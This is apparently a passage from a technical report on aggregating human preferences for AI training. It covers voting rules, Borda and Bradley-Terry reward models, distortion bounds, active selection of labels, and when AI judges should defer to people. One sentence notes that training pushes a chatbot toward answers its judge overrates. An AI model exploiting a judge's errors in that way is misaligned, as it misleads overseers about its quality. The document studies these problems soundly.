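The rule depends on people answering honestly and predicting fairly accurately how others will vote in each situation. Somebody must also have relevant evidence. If the raters comparing drug doses include a few pharmacists who expect everyone else to choose the longer answer, their predictions can reveal the mistake. If no rater knows anything about the drug, the votes will be the same whichever dose is correct, and no method of counting them will help. Studies that measure disagreement between experts and crowds roughly indicate how often such knowledge is missing.

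### When there is no right answer

The methods so far all assume that the question has a correct answer. On a contested question, such as how a chatbot should discuss eating meat, raters may disagree without any of them being factually wrong. In that case, choosing a voting rule means deciding whose preferences count and how much.

Suppose five raters rank three answers from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to B and A to C, so majority comparison picks A. The Borda count, a rule from the 18th century, gives an answer one point for each answer that a rater places below it. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

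*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same example with colours, and calls the Borda result counterintuitive because the favourite colour of three people out of five loses. But B is also a reasonable choice, since two raters put A last and nobody puts B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and notes the old criticism that it favours bland ones. Some public voting systems similarly reward agreement across opposing camps.

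More seriously, the Borda result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 3 points to 2. Every rater places C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and adding it changes the winner. Language models write many such near-duplicates. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody then has to decide which answers count as close.

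### What a reward model does with disagreement

Developers who train a reward model are choosing a voting rule, though they may not think of it that way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda counts when raters differ in ways that the data do not record. These unrecorded influences, which the paper calls hidden context, include a rater's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the more harmless one.

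In the proof, training converges when the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals that answer's average win rate in the labels. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the highest actual average gets the highest score. This average is equivalent to the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, evenly distributed comparisons and a score for each answer that training can adjust freely.

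In the example with five raters, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The best-fitting scores follow the same order, with A's set at zero:

| Answer | Majority contests won | Borda points | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1.2 |

With these scores, the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. More labels will not correct this, because the formula cannot fit all three comparisons at once. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the population is a mixture of different subgroups.

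The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour A falsely rank B last, A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so A wins.

Neither majority votes nor Borda counts measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If leaving it out benefits 80% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20% by 10 units each, users lose 1.2 units on average, even though 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

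Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, preference learning ranks answers by average benefit when the variation between people is random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But in general, no deterministic method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

Developers can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. They tested them on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range also made the models more cautious. On prompts designed to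 elicit a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored that answer higher 25% of the time. The more successful of two cautious versions did so 13% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, down from 68%. Predicting a range also helps to separate cases on which people disagree from cases the model has not learned, because the disagreement remains even with unlimited data.

### How much average benefit can be lost

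Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average value a training method can lose in the worst case. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by a number β. At β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

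If each person supplies one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. The reason is that very different populations can produce identical labels. For example, a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, 99% of the small group and 38% of the large one choose A over any alternative, so A wins half of its comparisons. People are indifferent between the other answers, so those comparisons are even too. The labels therefore give no sign that A is special, though its average value is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

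Asking each person for more than one comparison can help developers work out what mix of preferences a population holds. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under some conditions on the form of people's preferences. This requires developers to record which labels came from the same person.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to reward models, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a system whose answers would, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other system, rather than scoring answers. In the example with five raters, that system always gives answer A.

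Sometimes every answer loses to another by majority vote. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, in which a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle, but Nash learning can train a model to give each answer a third of the time.

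Reward-model training does worse in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. Without a limit on how far the system may move from its original version, the worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, roughly twice the minimum. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, people mostly compare answers A and B with a popular answer C, which the original model almost never writes. The limit keeps the system from switching to C, so it must choose between A and B, which people have seldom compared with each other. A tiny minority that strongly favours B can then raise B's score above A's, even though A is far better on average.

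### The case for a single reward

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the original model writes. Haghtalab also co-wrote the paper that reported the loss. When the two sets of answers match and developers cap extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. When they do not match, the distortion in a representative setting is roughly proportional to β times B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. If no answer is more than 100 times as common in one set as in the other, B is 4.6.

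This largely answers the objection that the exponential result raises against reward models in general, but it also makes the choice of comparisons more important. Labels collected in January match the January model better than the March model, which is another reason to keep collecting new ones. Active learning can also create a mismatch, because it selects pairs for how informative they are, not for how often the model writes them. In principle, developers can correct for this with importance weighting.

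Xiao and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds. They point out that developers usually collect only one label for each comparison, or replace several labels with a majority verdict. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, and the Borda count becomes the number of comparisons each answer wins. An answer that beats all the others gets the highest score. In the example with five raters, majority labels would restore A as the winner.

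The argument is sound for majority labels from enough raters but weaker for single labels, because the winner among the recorded labels may not be the winner in the population. If one randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs, A has a 36% chance of winning both its contests, B has a 40% chance of winning both of its own, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. Majority labels also discard the size of the minority, so they make a split of 51 to 49 look the same as unanimity and would not help the students who need the Pell Grant.

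One argument for the Borda count is also that it tends to select compromises, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Critics reply that the result may not be a compromise once a reward model has to generalise. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built on a fixed set of features can reverse a preference that every rater shares, because getting that comparison wrong lets it fit others better. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda count still fails important tests of fair voting when training includes a penalty for drift, while the same penalty improves the voting rule behind Nash learning.

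A system can also give different answers to different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that, with enough data, achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison from each person. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used both to simulate the comparisons and to measure how satisfied each group would be. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with the same answers for everyone. That group would get about 93% of the value of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. The researchers could not have measured this difference from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not record how much anyone likes a coffee. The method requires developers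 to list the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to.

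## Experiments on stored labels: which cases to label

The cheapest way to test a selection rule is on a dataset that people have already labelled. Researchers hide the labels, then reveal a few at a time for the cases the rule selects. After each batch, they retrain the model on all the labels revealed so far and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels gives a learning curve. They repeat the process with cases picked at random, and the rule is worth using only if its curve lies above the random one. Researchers usually run the whole comparison from several random starting points, known as seeds.

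Published savings usually measure how many fewer labels the rule needs than random selection to reach the same accuracy, which is the horizontal distance between the two learning curves. These curves flatten as labels accumulate, so a small gain in accuracy can look like a large saving. Suppose random selection reaches 70% accuracy with 10,000 labels and 71% with 20,000. A rule that reaches 71% with 10,000 labels halves the number needed, but on the same budget it raises accuracy by only one percentage point.

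### An early test on games and robots

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons actively in their 2017 experiments with video games and simulated robots. They trained several reward models on the same labels, drew many pairs of clips, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They also ran a variant that asked about random pairs, with labels computed from the true score of each game or task. Selection by disagreement did not reliably outperform random selection, and on some tasks it seemed to make the system worse. They called their rule a crude approximation and wrote that a system would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer.

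Those reward models were small networks, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. But the first test on language models, by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in 2022, was no more encouraging. They applied BALD, which picks cases on which several models confidently disagree, to preference labels and found no benefit over random selection.

### Preference labels for language models

Melo and colleagues got the same result for BALD two years later, on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and found a likely reason. Their pool held 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts, and BALD kept choosing comparisons that shared a post, so only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct.

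Their own rule, which adds a bonus for unusual posts, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection. The saving stayed between 31% and 33% with underlying language models ten and twenty times as large as the original, which had 7 billion parameters. Plain BALD did no better than random selection at either size. The 68% saving comes from a different test, in which models trained on the Reddit labels had to predict people's choices between summaries of news articles. Plain BALD also beat random selection in that test, though it had only 2,284 comparisons.

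In absolute terms, the models improved little. Melo and colleagues measured the average penalty per label, which is 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. On the Reddit test, most of the learning curve lies between 0.63 and 0.61, which corresponds to a typical probability of 53% or 54% for the summary that people chose.

Zhao and Jun's rule selects pairs whose better answer is still in doubt. They tested it on human verdicts about chatbot answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted the remaining verdicts more accurately than random selection and four other rules did. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up, perhaps because an early reward model identifies close pairs poorly.

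Zhao and Jun also had the trained reward models pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and used two larger reward models to judge the picks. The results favoured their rule over all five alternatives, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. A more accurate reward model did not always lead to clearly better answers.

Developers can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, to train the language model itself to make chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) select pairs for DPO with a ratio that investors use to weigh returns against risk. Before anyone labels a pair, they calculate how much the model would change if a person chose answer A and if the person chose answer B. They then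 divide the average of the two changes by their standard deviation and have people label the pairs with the highest ratios.

This turns out to be a familiar rule. If p is the model's own probability that people prefer A, the change is proportional to 1 − p if they choose A and to p if they choose B. When both outcomes count as equally likely, the ratio simplifies to

ratio = 1 / |1 − 2p|

which is 1.1 at p = 0.95, 2 at p = 0.75 and infinite at p = 0.5. The rule therefore ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. A second version weights the two outcomes by the model's own predictions, but it also produces the same order, which would explain why the two versions performed alike.

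Belakaria and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets, one with raters' choices and one with preferences inferred from votes on Reddit. The rule picked 64 of every 384 pairs for labelling. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models beat the dataset's preferred answers up to 5% more often than models trained on the same number of unselected pairs. The study had no other baseline, so the result is evidence for asking about near-ties but doesn't show whether the financial ratio in particular helped.

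*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight ways of choosing which pairs of answers to label, using two datasets and three language models, but the labels came from reward models instead of people. D-optimal design, applied to the last layer of the reward model being trained, led to the best ranking of answers and the least variation between runs. *Active Reward Modeling*, the later conference version, describes the ideal pairs as "not too obvious or too subtle". Choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality worked less well.

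In the same experiments, all the methods tended to learn faster when they could compare answers to different questions. That advantage may not carry over to human raters. A reward model only has to compare two scores, but a person might not know whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of tax law.

### Large gaps instead of near-ties

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their system, 30 language models answer each prompt, a selection rule picks two of the answers, and a judge decides which is better. Their two new rules favour pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference that is still plausible under the reward model. DRTS draws plausible scores at random and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

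The researchers used the labelled pairs to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The first results column is the average of four tests, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality. The second comes from a standard test of reward models.

| Pairs chosen for labelling | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
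|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| High score against low score (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| A large model's answer against a tiny model's, with no judging | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the two new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs or on the original UltraFeedback dataset, a widely used collection of the same size. This is the basis for the main claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, so the reduction was smaller.

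Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as too small to matter. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain comparison did worse than random selection for fine-tuning and was not clearly better for reward models.

These results count somewhat against the case for labelling near-ties, although the new rules still take uncertainty into account. DeltaUCB adds the uncertainty about a pair to the estimated lead, while Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the lead from the uncertainty. Suppose one answer leads by an estimated 1 point, give or take 3, in the first pair and by 6 points, give or take 0.5, in the second. DeltaUCB scores the pairs at 4 and 6.5 and selects the second for labelling, while Zhao and Jun's rule scores them at 2 and −5.5 and selects the first.

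The purpose of the labels explains much of the conflict. A reward model learns from the verdict, so an obvious verdict adds almost nothing. A language model trained with DPO also learns from the text of the two answers, because training pushes it towards one and away from the other, so an obvious pair can still be very useful. The last row of the table supports this. Nobody judged those pairs, because the method automatically labels the larger model's answer as better. It gave the best average for fine-tuning but was the worst way to train a reward model, and its advantage in fine-tuning shrank sharply with two other training methods.

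Noise probably matters too. Melikidze and colleagues argue that large gaps give a cleaner signal than comparisons between two similarly strong answers. Large gaps are easy to find in their pool, since the 30 models range from very weak to strong. The other experiments mostly had two answers per prompt and chose which prompts to use. Here every prompt gets one label, and the rule determines which of 435 possible pairs receives it.

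The judge was a language model, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The saving is therefore in AI judgements, which are already cheap, and each prompt also requires 30 answers. The experiment does not show whether the rules would rank the same way with human verdicts. Large-gap pairs are also the ones an automated judge can most safely decide alone, so the result is a poor argument for spending expert time on them. It suggests that experts' verdicts on close calls may be more useful for improving the judge than for fine-tuning the language model directly.

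### A test that random selection nearly won

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked whether active learning is still worthwhile when an AI judge can label everything. Their task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. A language model first filtered 277,902 German comments down to the 25,974 that mentioned immigration.

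Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. They answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement had been very low in a pilot with a single question. The training pool consisted of 3,800 comments with one verdict each. The other 1,200 got three or six verdicts each, and the majority verdict became the gold label for testing.

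Hakimi and colleagues started active learning with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds, reaching 530. They tried four selection rules: uncertainty sampling, BALD, Core-Set and BADGE. The last two favour a varied set of comments. They ran each rule with four text encoders, which are language models that turn a comment into numbers for a classifier, and with ten seeds per encoder.

No rule reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or from AI. The average heights of the rules' learning curves were within 0.04 of the random curve's, some higher and some lower. The curves plot accuracy as macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives hostile and non-hostile comments equal weight, although fewer than a quarter are hostile. The table averages this score over the four encoders, with GPT-5.2 as the AI judge.

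| Labels used for training | Number | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random selection | 530 | $44 | 0.691 |
| Human, uncertainty sampling | 530 | $44 | 0.707 |
| Human, whole training pool | 3,800 | $316 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2, same training pool | 3,800 | $4 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.2, all available comments | 24,774 | $28 | 0.750 |

With human labels, uncertainty sampling finished ahead of random selection on all four encoders, though by only 0.002 on one of them. With GPT-5.2's labels, its average lead fell to 0.002. Even its lead with human labels was small compared with the gain from labelling everything with AI, which cost less than the 530 human labels.

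Classifiers trained on all the AI labels scored higher than those trained on the 3,800 human labels with three of the four encoders. With the fourth, they scored lower, at 0.718 compared with 0.740. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, gave roughly the same scores as the human labels.

The $316 figure is also somewhat high because it was calculated by dividing the cost of the human study evenly between comments, although the test comments took three to six verdicts each. The training pool received 3,800 of about 8,150 verdicts, so dividing the cost by verdict puts its share nearer $190, which is still almost seven times the cost of the AI labels.

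The filtered pool probably explains part of the weak result for active learning. Only about 9% of the German comments in the unfiltered collection concerned immigration, so random selection from it would have labelled mostly irrelevant comments, and a good selection rule could have avoided many of them. Here a language model had already filtered out many irrelevant comments before selection began. Hakimi and colleagues therefore warn that the finding may not carry over to unfiltered pools.

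### Why people still had to check

All these scores depend on the crowd's majority verdicts being right, so the researchers had an expert label 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other, with average Cohen's kappas of 0.65 and 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence for majority voting on this task, but it comes from only one expert, who could share a bias with the crowd.

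Comparing the AI labels with human labels revealed errors that the AI labels alone could not have revealed. The crowd confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile. Every version of the AI judges marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Asking the two questions separately fixed similar over-labelling of comments about welfare and Islam, but not of those about border control.

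The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels gave more than 90% confidence on 2% to 14% of their errors, depending on the encoder. The share was 11% to 30% for those trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A scheme that sends low-confidence cases to people would leave more of these errors unreviewed, even where the classifier makes fewer errors overall.

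Hakimi and colleagues conclude that AI can largely replace people in labelling training data for such classifiers but that people remain essential as evaluators. The evidence supports this for a task that crowdworkers can do reasonably well, but it covers only that task in one language. GPT-5.2 also influenced which comments people labelled, because the researchers used an earlier set of its labels to include more hostile comments. The crowd labelled every comment afresh, which limits the effect on the results but does not remove it.

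### Cases that no model learns

A selection rule can also fail because it keeps choosing cases that the model cannot learn even with labels. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a wide range of active-learning methods on models that answer questions about photographs. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did no better than random selection. They tended to select groups of questions that the models never learned to answer, such as those about text in the picture or those that required outside knowledge.

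Suppose a model that cannot read must answer which street a sign names. Uncertainty sampling selects this question because the model is uncertain about the answer. A person supplies the right answer, but the model learns nothing that helps with the next sign, and uncertainty sampling soon selects another question like it. Random selection wastes labels on such questions only as often as they occur in the pool. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed many of these outliers, active learning needed far fewer labels.

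They found the outliers by tracking a model's confidence in the correct answer during training. This requires the labels, so the method can explain a failure on a stored dataset but cannot prevent one on new data. Developers could instead check whether earlier labels on a group of similar cases have improved predictions for that group, and stop requesting labels there if they have not.

A selection rule treats these outliers as cases that the model has not yet learned. People may find them easy and agree on every one. The remedy is to use a more capable model or, until there is one, to leave such cases to people. Rules that favour variety carry a related risk. Melo and colleagues warn that their bonus for unusual prompts might select nonsensical ones, since nonsense can be very unlike anything else in the pool.

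Uncertainty sampling never selects some unlearnable cases. In the TikTok study, nearly every classifier got the same few comments wrong. One comment combined a quotation about taking people as they are with a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a loaded term for a dominant national culture. The sarcasm could have been aimed at tolerance or at the demand to assimilate. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels were all about 90% confident in the reading that the crowd had rejected, so uncertainty sampling would have skipped the comment.

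### What stored labels leave out

Experiments on stored labels count every label equally, however hard the case was. Real raters may need much longer to choose between two long, closely matched answers than to make an obvious choice. If a rule saves 33% of the labels but each chosen case takes twice as long, raters spend 34% more time in total. A rule that prefers large gaps between the answers could save a larger share of time than of labels.

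The stored verdicts also come from the original project's mix of cases, so they cannot show whether raters would tire or improve when given many difficult cases in a row. Hakimi and colleagues note that a live study could produce different results if raters adjust their standards between rounds.

Most preference datasets hold only one verdict per pair, so querying a pair again returns the same verdict. This is a particular problem for rules that favour near-ties, because the theory behind them assumes that each repeated query gets a fresh verdict. Researchers also can't give the original rater more time, a reference book or a colleague to argue with, which may be what a hard case needs most.

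The answers in these experiments are fixed too. Belakaria and colleagues updated their language model after every batch, but still drew the next batch's answers from the original dataset. In a live feedback loop, the answers would change with each round of training, and experiments on stored labels cannot show which selection rule would keep the reward model accurate on the new ones.

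## Experiments on stored labels: when an AI judge should pass a case on

Active learning chooses the cases whose labels will improve a model. Deferral concerns the verdict itself. For each case, an automated judge either decides or passes the case to a person or a stronger judge, and it should pass the case on when

machine's chance of error > person's chance of error + cost of asking

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule gives the lowest possible error rate when asking is free. Their analysis also allows for a cost, which has to be in the same unit as the errors. If a lay rater's verdict costs $2 and a wrong verdict does $20 of harm, asking costs as much as a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a wrong verdict.

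The table applies the rule to three invented cases. The machine is equally unsure about all of them.

| Case | Machine's error | Person's error | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle gears, cyclist at $2 | 40% | 5% | 10 points | Pass on |
| Drug doses, lay rater at $2 | 40% | 45% | 10 points | Keep |
| Drug doses, pharmacist at $6 | 40% | 5% | 30 points | Pass on |

Many systems decide whether to pass a case to a person by looking only at the machine's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, showed that this amounts to assuming the person is equally likely to be wrong on every case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising a form without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should decide despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows some other illness very well,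 the model should pass more of those cases to the doctor than its confidence alone would suggest. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, so the evidence for the principle is mainly mathematical.

To apply the full rule, a system has to learn where the person tends to be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag do this with a record of the person's past verdicts on cases with known answers. They add "defer" to the labels a classifier can choose. Training raises the score of the correct label on every example, and also that of "defer" on examples the person got right. With enough data, the scores become proportional to the probability that each label is correct and, for "defer", the probability that the person is right. If label A has a probability of 60%, label B 40%, and the person is right 90% of the time on such cases, "defer" has the highest score.

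They also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Suppose a person is always right on one large group of cases, and a simple classifier can fit either that group or a smaller one, but not both. A classifier trained alone compromises and may do badly on both, while one trained with the option to defer can leave the large group to the person and learn the small one well.

This is rarely possible with preference data, because most datasets have no independent answer to check a rater's verdict against. The main experiments with AI judges therefore rely only on the judge's confidence.

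### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the user choose how often an AI judge should agree with people, for example 90% of the time. Their method then finds how confident the judge has to be:

1. The judge model reads five example verdicts and predicts which of two new answers a rater would prefer. It does this five times, with examples from a different rater each time where the data allow. The confidence score is the average probability of the favoured answer across these "simulated annotators".
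2. The researchers run the judge on 500 pairs that people have already labelled, and record its confidence and whether it agreed with the human majority.
3. They start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they use the binomial distribution to calculate the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible, and they stop before it exceeds 10%.
4. The judge decides new cases above the threshold and passes the rest to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If the last judge is not confident enough either, the case gets no verdict.

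Suppose 200 of the 500 pairs are above a threshold, and the judge disagrees with people on 14 of them, or 7%. If the true rate were 10%, 14 or fewer disagreements would occur 9% of the time, so the threshold passes a test at 90% confidence. With 15 disagreements it would fail. When several judges work in sequence, each has to pass a stricter test so that the guarantee holds for all of them together.

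The simulated annotators brought GPT-4-turbo's confidence much closer to its accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average gap between the two fell from 0.196 to 0.039. But it fell to 0.079 even when the example verdicts were random, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating real raters.

Jung and colleagues tested the whole method on the same kind of summaries, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as successive judges. With a target of 90% agreement, the judges decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The two cheaper judges made more than half of these decisions. The researchers also tested GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold chosen only because it gave 90% agreement on the 500 pairs. It decided about as many pairs (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of runs, so the safety margin in step 3 is needed to meet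 the target reliably.

The other 44.3% of pairs still need a verdict. Out of a million pairs, that is 443,000, but the budget covers 10,000 human judgements. All three judge models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably decide more of the pairs. But no judge can reliably predict the majority when people are almost evenly split.

### A simpler method with a weaker guarantee

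*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a newer method that asks the judge only twice, once with the two answers in each order, because AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The entropy of this average, the measure used in uncertainty sampling, is 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, so the judge would probably pass the case on. The first order alone would have suggested high confidence.

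The threshold is also simpler. It is the loosest one for which the labelled cases satisfy

errors ≤ α × accepted cases − 1

where α is the permitted error rate. With 200 accepted cases and an α of 10%, this allows 19 errors, while the binomial test in the earlier example allowed 14. The looser rule lets the judge decide more cases, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 10% on average over possible sets of labelled cases. The guarantee of Jung and colleagues holds for at least 90% of such sets individually. For one specialised judge, Badshah and colleagues report an average error rate of 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between splits, so many individual runs must have exceeded 10%.

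The table gives the share of cases that two judges decided on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Permitted error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 25% | 56% | 80% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 54% | 79% | 95% | 100% |

When the permitted error rate is halved from 10% to 5%, the AI judge passes on almost every case. The difficulty of the cases matters as much. At 10%, the larger model decided 94% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, two smaller judges decided only 2% and 11%. The models are from 2024, so the figures are more dated than the method.

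In a comparison on MT-Bench at 10%, four judges decided 25% to 54% of cases with SCOPE and 17% to 23% with Trust or Escalate. This probably overstates SCOPE's advantage, because Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of Trust or Escalate's five simulated annotators instead of averaging their probabilities. That left only three possible confidence levels and in effect admitted only unanimous cases. The two guarantees also differ in strength. SCOPE also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which developers of commercial models may not provide.

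### What the guarantees leave open

Both methods guarantee agreement with human labels, but those labels can be wrong. If lay raters and the AI judge both favour longer answers about drug doses, they will agree closely in the calibration data, and the judge will meet the threshold for deciding such questions alone.

Random mistakes in the labels, such as those made by careless raters, have the opposite effect and make the method too cautious. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 2%, and its true error rate fell to 2%. Developers would notice such a drop in coverage at once, but a bias that raters share with the judge makes the method too confident without any such sign.

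The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the cases the judge decides. An error rate of 7% on nine tenths of them and 37% on the rest still averages 10%. If the second group is all medical questions, someone who sees only the overall figure will miss a serious problem.

New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on RewardBench and applied it to harder comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, error rates reached 20% against a target of 10%. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, taking the calibration answers and the test answers from different chatbots. The judges still met a 90% target in 90.7% of runs, but they decided only 32% of cases.

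That second result is encouraging for a feedback loop, where each round of training changes the chatbot's answers. But training also pushes a chatbot towards answers that its judge overrates, and the test involved no such pressure. Developers would be wise to recalibrate after each round on a random sample of new output. They cannot simply reuse labels from active learning, because those cases are not typical. The sample can be small, because coverage in the SCOPE experiments had nearly levelled off at 200 labels, which is 2% of a budget of 10,000.

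A person may not do any better than the judge on the cases it passes on. Jung and colleagues had three to five people compare each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. An average of 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on pairs the judges had decided, compared with 81.5% on pairs the judges had declined. The second figure shows less agreement than it seems to, because three raters choosing at random would average 75%.

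So the assumption that the person's error is constant is false here. People make more errors on the cases the judge declines. Many of these cases are probably near-ties or matters of taste, on which one more rater adds little. Only live experiments can show how people perform when such cases make up most of their work.

### Predicting the best mix of labels

Another approach is to look for the mix of human and AI labels that would train the best reward model, without using the judge's confidence. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called HyPER. It was built on MultiPref, a collection of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by both people and GPT-4. Researchers can also use MultiPref to study how raters disagree.

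Miranda (2024) explains the procedure in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post on the same project. The researchers train reward models on various mixes of the labels and measure each model's score on RewardBench. For each mix, they count how many comparisons of each kind, such as those with long prompts or very similar answers, went to people. They then fit a quadratic regression to predict the score from these counts. With it, they can estimate the scores of many new mixes without training a reward model for each one, and they choose the mix with the highest predicted score.

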